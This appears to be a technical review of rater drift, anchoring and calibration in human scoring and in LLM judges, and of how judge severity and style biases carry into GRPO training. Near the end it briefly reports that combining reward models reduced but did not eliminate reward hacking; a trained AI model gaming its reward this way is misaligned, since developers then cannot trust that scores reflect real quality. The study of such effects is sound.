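The simplest way to add drift to the Rasch model is to give each time period its own severity, averaged over all the raters. But if one rater's severity rises by 0.5 and another's falls by 0.5, the average stays the same and the model shows no drift. Other versions therefore estimate each rater's severity separately in each period. Uto's version also assumes that a rater's severity in one period is probably close to that in the period before. It estimates how much each rater's severity tends to change between periods, and by default starts from a typical change of about 0.14, on a scale where the standard deviation of examinees' ability is 1.

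Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed raters of an essay in California's Golden State Examination over five successive periods. Unusually harsh or lenient raters drifted towards the mean. During the scoring, the researchers gave feedback on severity to "table leaders", who interpreted it and reported to the raters. The researchers had planned to compare this with a control condition, but the comparison failed, they believed because of contamination among the table leaders. The study therefore doesn't show that feedback brought the raters together. Part of the convergence could be a statistical effect, because a rater who looks extreme in one period partly by chance will tend to look less extreme in the next.

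In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015) analysed nearly two years of scores that classroom observers gave to middle-school teachers. The observers' scoring drifted most in their first days, and they never settled on a common level of severity. Individual differences can be very stable over longer periods. *Marking consistency over time*, from the English exam board AQA, describes a ten-year study by Lunz and O'Neill in which most judges kept their own level of leniency despite retraining.

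Raters who drift don't all drift in the same direction. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that the judges of a televised dance competition gave higher scores over 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again. The dancers and students may have improved, but ratings also rose in a two-week experiment in which people rated short stories in random order. Examiners in clinical exams for medical students became harsher instead. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports that they scored the same videos 1.3 points (6.2%) lower late in an exam than early in it. The exams' ordinary scores showed no significant linear trend, so the drift was visible only in the scores for identical performances.

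Even where drift is real, it may barely affect final results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes the company's analysis of a test that several US states used from 2016 to 2018. Its researchers compared raters' scores with experts' scores for the same responses. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short answers in English. For essays, it became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one scaled-score point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. This is a net effect, so harsher scoring in one part of a test may have offset more lenient scoring in another.

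A second study from the company, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), covered 1,329 raters and 644,670 scores. Accuracy didn't change over time for the raters as a group, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. The study measured accuracy as the distance between a rater's score and the experts' score, regardless of which was higher. A rater who went from slightly too harsh to slightly too lenient would therefore appear not to have changed.

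A uniform change in severity may also be the less important kind of drift. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, simulated changes in raters' severity and in their discrimination, meaning how well they distinguish better responses from worse ones. Changes in severity had a minimal effect on how accurately the scores classified examinees, and changes in discrimination had a larger one. Discrimination should matter more in GRPO too. If a judge becomes worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones but still rewards a friendly tone, tone accounts for more of the difference in scores, and training promotes it more strongly.

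### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen score or example on a new judgment. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) distinguish two ways in which earlier essays can affect the score of the next. In assimilation, the new score moves towards the earlier ones, which is anchoring in the usual sense. In a contrast effect, the new score moves away from them, so an average essay gets a higher score after a poor one.

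Early experiments mostly found contrast. In one that Zhao and colleagues describe, college students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after poor essays than after good ones. But the raters in these experiments were usually untrained and scored few essays. Professional raters seem more prone to assimilation, where a score is pulled toward the one before it, and an earlier study of a large standardized test found that the effect was weaker when more time passed between ratings. At the 2004 Olympics, gymnasts' scores correlated at 0.31 with the previous gymnast's score, after researchers controlled for order of appearance, which was related to ability.

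Zhao and colleagues analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave over five days in a Chinese university entrance exam. At least two raters scored each essay out of 20. For every score, the researchers counted how many of the rater's previous nine scores were high (16 or more). Raters gave higher scores after a run of high ones, and more experienced raters were less susceptible. The scoring system distributed the essays at random, so a run of good essays should not have predicted another good one. But gradual drift could produce a similar pattern. If a rater is more lenient in the afternoon than in the morning, afternoon scores will tend to be high and to follow other high scores, even if the earlier scores don't influence the later ones.

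Anchoring is easier to demonstrate when a rater sees somebody else's score for the same work. Garry, McCool and O'Neill, in *Are Moderators Moderate?*, tested this with politics exams. Many universities have a second marker, or moderator, who sees the first mark and can change it. They found that moderators changed the first mark by less than two independent markers differed from each other. Suppose independent markers would give an essay 62 and 54. If the second marker sees the 62 and settles on 58, the two marks differ by 4 points instead of 8, and the marking looks more reliable than it is.

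A second marker who moves towards the first mark isn't necessarily making a mistake, because a competent colleague's opinion is evidence about the essay. But the second mark is then no longer an independent check on the first. Garry and colleagues recommend independent marking as more objective and reliable, although it costs more to administer. Similarly, if a developer shows a new judge its predecessor's scores, agreement between the two is not independent evidence that both are right.

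Testing organisations also use "anchor" in a sense unrelated to this bias. An anchor set is a fixed collection of responses with agreed scores, which raters rescore so that the organisation can check or correct their scoring. If raters can see the agreed scores, the set can cause anchoring. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes a programme that, to prevent this, mixed expert-scored responses with ordinary ones so that raters could not easily tell them apart.

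### Rescoring old responses

Many testing programmes use trend scoring to check for drift between years. Current raters rescore some of the responses from an earlier year, and analysts test whether the new scores are higher or lower than the old ones. Because the responses are the same, a systematic difference seems to mean that the scoring has changed.

Two reports from ETS, the organisation that runs the GRE, show that the choice of which responses are rescored can produce such a difference by itself. In an invented example, a task is scored 1 or 2, and one response in five deserves a 1. Raters gave the wrong score 10% of the time in the original year, so 26% of responses received a 1. Their error rate is still 10%, so there has been no drift. Analysts now have 200 of the old responses rescored, chosen either in proportion to the original scores or with equal numbers of each score.

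| Sample | Old scores of 1 and 2 | Higher now | Lower now | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 52 and 148 | 18 | 18 | 82% |
| Balanced | 100 and 100 | 35 | 12 | 77% |

In the balanced sample, the raters appear to have become more lenient. This is because about 31% of the responses with an old score of 1 deserved a 2, and most of those get a 2 on rescoring. Only about 3% of the responses with an old score of 2 deserved a 1. The balanced sample has extra 1s, so it also has extra mistakes that rescoring corrects upwards. An ordinary paired *t*-test on these figures gives a *t* of about 3.4, which most analysts would accept as strong evidence of drift.

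In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) calculated that sampling can distort both the *t*-statistic and the rate of exact agreement, as in the last column of the table. Weighting the responses back to their original proportions gives each statistic the right expected value, but the usual significance tests may still fail because they also depend on how much the statistic varies from sample to sample.

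Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested a better solution. It requires a second rater to have independently scored some of the same responses in the original year. Analysts take the responses that first received a 1 and compare the current raters' scores with those second scores. In the example, about 35% of these responses would have received a 2 from a second rater in the original year, and 35% receive a 2 now, so the comparison correctly shows no drift. Analysts repeat this for every other score and combine the results into a single test.

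Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 repetitions of each. Without drift, the ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms with balanced samples and generally too many with mixed ones (half balanced, half proportional). Only proportional samples kept the rate under control. The tests that used second scores had average false-alarm rates of only 1.2% to 2.2% in all three designs, and still detected real drift well, except in small samples or when the drift was slight.

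The researchers also compared *t*-tests with ordinal statistics, which use the order of the scores but not the size of the differences between them. The best *t*-based test detected drift slightly more often, but this advantage was tiny compared with the effect of using the second scores. The simulated scores were mostly symmetrical, which may have favoured the *t*-tests.

A proportional sample may contain too few responses with a rare score to show whether raters are misapplying that part of the rubric. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, uses a mixed sample partly for this reason.

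Both ETS reports state that their results also apply to automated scoring, and the 2025 report specifically includes comparing a scoring engine with a revised version of itself. A developer who tests a new judge on equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring old answers could therefore find drift that doesn't exist. The better test would require two independent sets of scores from the old judge's period, as well as the new judge's scores.

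### Calibration and the assignment of raters

Trend scoring detects drift that has already happened. To prevent drift, programmes use calibration, in which raters score responses with known scores and must show they can apply the rubric accurately.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes how raters were trained and monitored for one large US test. Raters studied the rubric and a set of anchor responses that illustrated each score, then practised with feedback. To qualify, they had to score at least 70% of the responses correctly in one of two sets of ten, and come within one point on the rest. During scoring, 5% of the responses had expert scores, and two raters independently scored another 15%. Supervisors used the results to decide whose work to check.

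Ten responses are too few to measure a rater's accuracy well. Ignoring the rule about larger errors, a rater who gives the correct score only 60% of the time has about a 62% chance of reaching 70% on at least one of the two sets. The checks throughout scoring are therefore more informative than the entrance test, although raters who did better on the entrance test were also more accurate later.

Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied how often raters need calibration. They had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of calibration on the first day lasted at least three days, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often than daily was unlikely to make scores less accurate. However, the essays did not necessarily have the same distribution of scores as in normal GRE scoring, and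 accuracy may have depended on the type of essay question. Three days is also short compared with the months or years over which other studies found drift.

Since calibration doesn't make all raters equally severe, programmes also adjust scores for severity. This works only if the raters' assignments overlap. For example, *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, a short article on a study by Hung and Wang (2012), describes five managers who rated 238 workers on four occasions. One manager always gave the lowest ratings. The managers apparently rated different departments, so this manager may have been severe or the department may have been weaker. The article's conclusion that the manager was severe depends on the assumption that the departments were equally good.

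A programme can link one year to the next by employing some of the same raters in both. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, calls these "anchor" raters and explains how the method can fail. Suppose raters A, B, C and D work in both years, and A and C are more lenient relative to B and D in the second year than in the first. The table gives invented severities for the two possible explanations, with a new rater, K, for comparison.

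| Rater | Last year | This year, if A and C changed | This year, if B and D changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| K | – | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The differences between raters are the same in both of this year's columns, so this year's scores cannot show which column is right. If the raters were 0.6 more severe, the same scores imply that every candidate was 0.6 better. O'Neill recommends checking each rater's history, since raters who have been stable in the past are less likely to have changed, and using enough anchor raters that a few unstable ones stand out.

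The method also assumes that the anchor raters don't all change together, because then their relative positions would stay the same and the change would go unnoticed. That assumption is fairly safe for people who work independently, but less safe for a panel of automated judges from one family, whose developer may have updated all of them with the same data. If the panel rescored old answers, a shared change in severity would show up, because the answers would not have changed.

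### Continuity and validity

Trend scoring and anchor raters show whether scores still mean what they used to, but not whether the earlier scores were right. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes a similar distinction between two kinds of correction. Adjusting for drift supports decisions about scores relative to past scores, while statistical models of raters support decisions based on direct measures of inconsistency and inaccuracy.

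The difference matters especially if the earlier rater was biased. Suppose an old judge gave an undeserved extra point to answers with a reassuring phrase, as in the headache example, and the new judge doesn't. The developer has both judges score the same two answers and finds the new judge's average is half a point lower. The last two columns show different ways of returning the new judge to the old standard.

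| Answer | Deserved score | Old judge | New judge | New judge with 0.5 added | New judge retrained to match the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| With the phrase | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |

Adding half a point to every score restores the old average and makes scores comparable across years, but it doesn't restore the preference for the phrase and has no effect on GRPO. Retraining the new judge to reproduce each old score also restores the preference, so the developer's attempt to correct drift teaches the next model trained on those scores to use the phrase. If the new judge had shared the preference from the start, perhaps because it descended from the old one, trend scoring would have found no drift and the developer would have had no reason to investigate.

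A developer can check continuity by having the new judge rescore old answers and comparing the results with the old scores. Checking whether the scores are valid requires a comparison with scores that don't derive from earlier judges, such as those from human experts or an answer key. Experts can also be wrong, and those trained on the same rubric may make the same mistakes, so the strongest check is whether the judge's scores predict something that matters outside the test.

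Making raters more consistent doesn't necessarily make their scores better at predicting outcomes. *Examining rater effects on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System* analysed a popular measure of how teachers interact with children, whose scores are only weakly related to children's outcomes. Differences in observers' severity seemed a possible reason. The study, which covered 77 teachers and 13 observers, found significant rater effects in all three areas the measure covers, but adjusting for them did not strengthen the relation between scores and outcomes. A sample this small could have missed a slight improvement. The measure may also fail to capture the parts of teaching that matter most for those outcomes, which adjusting for severity could not correct.

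## Rater audits of automated judges across versions

Testing organisations usually have to estimate raters' severity from partly overlapping assignments, because no person can mark every essay. Language models can, and in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 of them each score the same essays three times. The judges came from Anthropic's Claude, Amazon's Nova, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were student essays in English. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the scores. The audit took about 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

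### Different severity, similar correlations

Llama 3.3 70B graded the Portuguese essays an average of 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them an average of 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a judge lowers every score by the same amount, so a developer who compares judges by correlation alone would miss this difference.

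Two trained raters scored each English essay, so the judges can be compared with people. The raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% apart. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people isn't quite fair. Standard deviation avoids this problem, and by that measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters' did.

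A judge's severity also depends on the instructions. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the ranking of judges by severity, but rewording the Portuguese one barely changed it. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges much harsher and others more lenient. A correction that a developer measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the ranking of the judges themselves. The ranking used weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Correcting for severity made 16 pairs of judges change places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test therefore found no evidence of distortion, but it could not have detected a reversal smaller than about 0.1, which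 is half the range of the judges' kappas (0.18 to 0.38).

### Five version changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. The table gives their results on the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli calculated the shifts before rounding.

| Version change | Average score relative to people | Shift | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
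| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Their direction varied even within a model family, since Sonnet became more lenient with one release and much harsher with the next.

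Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which a new version changes severity but agrees with people about as well as before. The results refuted this, because kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs. But that conclusion depends on measuring agreement with kappa, which falls when one rater's scores are lower overall. Correlation never changed by more than 0.03. A developer who monitored only correlation would have thought Sonnet 4.6 a slightly better judge than Sonnet 4.5 and missed that it scored essays 133 points lower on average.

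### Why repetition doesn't improve accuracy

A common way to make a judge more reliable is to ask it several times and average the scores. This reduces only the variation between repeated calls to the same judge about the same essay, which had a standard deviation of 43 points in the Portuguese scores. The standard deviation was about 64 points for differences in severity between judges and 59 for individual judges' reactions to particular essays.

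Averaging reduces only the last of these. The 43 points fall to 25 with three calls and to 14 with ten. The severity and the reaction to the particular essay are the same in every call, so they remain in the average. With three calls, the judges' typical error relative to the human scores (the root-mean-square error) was 191 points. We estimate from these figures that it would have been about 194 points with one call and 189 with an unlimited number.

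Nine of the 12 judges met the audit's consistency standard with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the remaining inconsistency came from random token sampling, which a developer can turn off. Accuracy was harder to achieve. The best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained raters on only one of the four sets of English essays.

### Calibration and monitoring

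Sunkavalli then tested several remedies that were not in the original plan, so these tests are exploratory. The simplest remedy was to have a judge score some essays that people had already scored, calculate the average difference, and add it to the judge's other scores.

| Correction | Typical error on other essays (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, 10 essays | 167 |
| Average difference, 30 essays | 162 |
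| Average difference, 100 essays | 160 |
| Average and spread, 100 essays | 154 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten essays. The remaining error comes partly from the judges and partly from the human reference scores, which are also imprecise.

Mean squared error is the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences, so we can calculate each judge's error with its severity removed. Sonnet 4.6's error would fall from 243 points, the largest of the 12, to about 153, the smallest. Llama 3.3 70B's would fall only from 183 to about 180, making it the least accurate. A judge's average is therefore a poor guide to how well it distinguishes between essays.

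Calibration helps most when a score has to reach a pass mark, but not enough to make these judges safe to use alone. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite initially wrongly failed 56% of all essays, measured against the human reference. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

Detecting a version change is easier than correcting one because it requires no human scores. As in trend scoring, both versions score the same essays, and a paired *t*-test compares the results. With 20 essays, this test would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift between the Opus models would need about 100 essays. The difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, depending on the pair, so the average difference over 20 essays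 has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which makes a 19-point shift hard to distinguish from zero.

### Which cases judges find difficult

Correcting for severity assumes that the rest of a judge's behaviour resembles a human rater's. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this with 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 open models of at most 14 billion weights had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to the human scores and the model scores, which gave two estimates of every summary's quality and a predicted score for every rater.

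They then measured how far the actual scores were from the predictions. If the model predicts 4.2 for each of three raters and they give 5, 4 and 3, the differences are 0.8, 0.2 and 1.2, which average 0.73. A high average means the raters found the summary hard to score consistently, even after the model adjusts for their severity.

Human and model estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their average misses, which measure how hard a summary is to judge, had a correlation of only 0.145. When Cong and colleagues used only the three expert raters and the seven larger models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for difficulty. So the expert raters and larger models agreed more about which summaries were good, but not about which were hard to judge.

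Whether more cases were hard for the models or for people depended on the quality being judged. For factual consistency, meaning whether the article supports what the summary claims, 75% of cases counted as hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A developer who sends difficult cases to human reviewers should therefore not assume that the models can handle a case because people largely agree on it. Disagreement among the models can also miss a preference they share. If all 17 favoured the same style, the Rasch model would count that preference as part of a summary's quality, and their scores would match its predictions well.

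### A datasheet for judges

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish a datasheet for each judge, as manufacturers do for measuring instruments. Dark current is the current a light sensor produces in complete darkness. For a judge, the equivalent is choosing a winner between two identical or empty answers when it could have declared a tie. Llama 3.1 8B did this 67% of the time, while the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 never did.

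The next test uses pairs of answers that cover the same required points in different words. The judge compares each pair in both orders. Choosing the same answer twice indicates a preference for its wording, and choosing the same position twice indicates position bias.

| Judge | Chose a winner | Same answer in both orders | Same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 3% | 97% |
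| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26% | 0% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 8B's preferences would largely cancel out if a developer showed it each pair of responses in both orders, but many of Qwen2.5 14B's would not. If Qwen2.5 14B consistently favours certain kinds of wording, those preferences could influence a model trained on its judgments. The two judges look equally bad if the datasheet reports only how often they chose a winner.

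Usami and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5 32B a stricter instruction to declare a tie when answers differ only in style. It stopped choosing winners between equivalent answers, but when one answer covered one more required point than the other, it picked the better answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. The instruction made the judge require a larger difference before choosing a winner, but did not make it better at detecting differences.

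The datasheet has so far been demonstrated on three judges scoring artificial answers, with no human verdicts for comparison. *LLJ Cards* (2026) also proposes a way to document judges. Such documents need to state which answers the judge scored, because reliability figures partly reflect the sample, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns. For example, almost any judge will look consistent on a mix of excellent and terrible answers.

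### What causes drift in a model

Unlike a human rater, a judge model with fixed weights doesn't tire, and it has no memory of the previous answer if it receives each one in a separate call. Any drift in its judgments must therefore come from a new version, the system that runs the model, or what the judge is shown. A judge that is still being trained, as in DeepSeek-V4, is in effect a new version after every update.

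Developers can't always control when a version changes. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Google-hosted Gemini judge changed its labels between scoring rounds, although the researchers had changed nothing. They fixed the version for all later scoring and rescored some of the earlier answers on the same day as the new ones. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit, before the model could score the English essays.

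The second cause is the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model. Small numerical differences in it can change a token and everything that follows. *Exact on Paper* (2026) keeps the model, software and processor the same and switches one serving feature at a time. Individual graded answers changed even when the overall result still looked acceptable. The changes Sunkavalli reported between versions may include such effects, because all the judges ran on one hosted platform and the audit couldn't tell whether a change came from new weights or from how the platform ran the models.

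A judge is shown both answers and instructions. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. This is likely in training, where the trained model's answers change continually. Changing the prompt's format can have a similar effect. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a small Qwen judge passed more criteria when it received the whole rubric at once than when it received one criterion at a time. The increase was largest for criteria at the beginning and in the middle of the list. The results changed much less when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the judge.

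If scores fall after several of these things have changed, a developer needs to know whether the judge or the system under evaluation caused the drop. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem by deliberately changing the judge, in one case using a smaller model and in another keeping the same model but giving it a stricter prompt.

### Which rater effects reach training

We can now work out which of these effects a trained model would pick up. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is the sum of four parts:

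score = quality + severity + style bonus + random error

Subtracting the group's mean, as GRPO does, removes severity and leaves the other three:

score − mean = (quality − mean quality) + (bonus − mean bonus) + (error − mean error)

The random error can mislead training on a single prompt. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that it can turn a positive advantage negative, most easily for answers scored close to the mean. Over many prompts, these errors tend to average out, while the effect of the style bonus accumulates.

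Here is one group of four answers, two of which use bullet points. Each cell gives the judge's score and, in brackets, the advantage after dividing by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Fair judge | 2 points harsher | Uses half the range | Adds 2 points for bullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 9 (+1.34) | 7 (+1.34) | 7.5 (+1.34) | 9 (+1.00) |
| B, bullets | 7 (+0.45) | 5 (+0.45) | 6.5 (+0.45) | 9 (+1.00) |
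| C, plain | 5 (−0.45) | 3 (−0.45) | 5.5 (−0.45) | 5 (−1.00) |
| D, bullets | 3 (−1.34) | 1 (−1.34) | 4.5 (−1.34) | 5 (−1.00) |

The harsher judge has exactly the same effect on training as the fair judge. With the fair judge, the advantages of the two bulleted answers add up to −0.89, so this group discourages bullet points. They add up to zero with the judge that favours bullets, so the group doesn't discourage them.

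It also makes no difference here if a judge uses only half the range, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the spread. Sunkavalli found that judges clearly compressed the scale on two of the four English sets, scoring weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly. On another set, they did the opposite. Without the division, as in some of the variants that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares, a judge that used half the range would produce advantages half as large, and the model would learn more slowly from its scores.

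Human ratings show the same separation. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), groups from different countries used the rating scale differently. Adjusting for the average and spread of each person's ratings removed almost all of the overall difference between groups, but differences on particular descriptions of the music remained.

The halo effect also remains after the subtraction, though Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the judges showed more of it than trained people. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect, from 0.31 to 0.16, where zero means none. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges considered one criterion at a time.

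### When severity doesn't cancel

The cancellation depends on three conditions. The first is that the same judge scores the whole group. If Sonnet 4.5 scored two of four equally good essays and Sonnet 4.6 scored the other two, the first pair would probably get positive advantages because Sonnet 4.5 is more lenient. A hosted judge that changes version during a batch could cause this without the developer knowing.

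The second condition is that training compares scores with the group's mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* mentions a method that compares them with a constant instead. If the constant is 6, answer B in the example scores one point above it with the fair judge, so training would encourage the answer. With the harsher judge, it scores one point below the constant, and training would discourage it.

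The third is that the scale has enough room. If a judge can only pass or fail an answer, a more severe judge has a higher pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, answers A, B and C pass, and training mainly discourages D. With a pass mark of 8, only A passes, and training mainly encourages A. With a pass mark of 10, every answer fails and the group has no effect on training.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this resolution matters by training models on either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where gpt-oss-20b was the judge. Yet gpt-oss-20b's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. A judge that distinguishes between more answers can apparently be more useful in training even if it makes more mistakes.

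Outside reinforcement learning, when a harsher judge filters training data with a fixed pass mark, less data gets through and the mixture may change. A harsher judge can also distort comparisons between models. If a developer had Sonnet 4.5 score one model's essays and Sonnet 4.6 score those of an equally good successor, the successor would appear 133 points worse. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating each version on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was about 13 points or less in 95% of cases.

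A filter that keeps a fixed share of answers will keep the same ones if a new judge is equally harsher on all of them, but other changes in the judge can alter the selection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of machine learning research proposals, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Choosing at random would have changed about 70%. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them, and recalibration cannot separate proposals with identical scores.

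A more serious limitation for a developer worried about inherited preferences is that the 20-essay monitor checks the average score, which mostly doesn't affect training. Suppose that ten of the 20 essays use bullet points, and that a new judge scores those ten essays 50 points higher than the old judge did and the other ten 50 points lower. The average would stay the same, so the monitor would detect no change, but the next model would learn to use more bullet points. The developer would have to compare the two judges separately for each style to detect this.

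## Tests of mixed panels, judge rotation and lineage audits

A developer who can't tell which preferences a judge has can use several judges and hope that their preferences cancel out. Verga and colleagues tested this for evaluation in 2024. Their panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge and was less biased towards any one model's answers. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models in training, which reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Combining them helped more when the reward models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. That would make sense if reward models keep some of their base models' preferences, as the comparison of Llama and Gemma suggests.

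### One rubric and five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters in training. They trained the same small Qwen3 model on medical questions with five judges, keeping the rubrics and settings the same. GPT-4o-mini graded the trained models on the English conversations in HealthBench. The untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. The ranking of the judges also depended on the subject, as DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost the best for medicine but the worst of the five for science.

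The researchers then combined judges in pairs. The last column of the table shows the scores that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, gave the same saved answers.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| GPT-4o (an additional run) | 0.335 | 0.285 |
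| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with mask | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting and mask | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone. The pair did better with a disagreement mask, which removes an answer from training if the judges' ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The mask replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in the group, which sets the answer's advantage to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The mask removed about 5% of answers.

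Confidence weighting uses the probabilities behind a judge's rating. Suppose one judge puts 90% of its probability on a rating of 4 and 10% on a 5, while another is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3, with variances of 0.09 and 1. Each judge then gets the weight

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + variance)

which is 0.92 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second. The combined rating is 3.7, slightly closer to the confident judge than the plain average of 3.55.

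The best combination used both methods and came first under both graders. The evidence for the mask alone is weaker. With GLM as the grader, Gemini and DeepSeek with the mask scored lower than DeepSeek alone. Each HealthBench result also seems to come from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the variation. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, the same pair scored 0.314 without a mask, and 0.273, 0.330 and 0.301 when the mask removed 2%, 5% and 9% of answers. There is no obvious reason why removing 2% would lower the score and removing 5% would raise it. In science, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

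### When the mask discards the right verdict

Two judges can disagree because one has noticed something the other missed. In later runs, Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the mask removed a quarter of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of the answers removed. If the judges had differed only in taste, each would have given the higher rating some of the time. The mask therefore removed answers largely because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the harsher judge.

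One question was whether anyone may overrule a girl who refuses to give her mother bone marrow. The rubric required a clear statement that nobody should, but the trained model produced an argument that overruling her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek's rating was right by the rubric, and training on it alone would probably have discouraged the answer. With the mask, the answer had no effect on training. Confidence weighting would not have favoured DeepSeek, because an expected rating of 4.99 means that GPT-4o-mini had put nearly all its probability on 5 and would have received almost the full weight.

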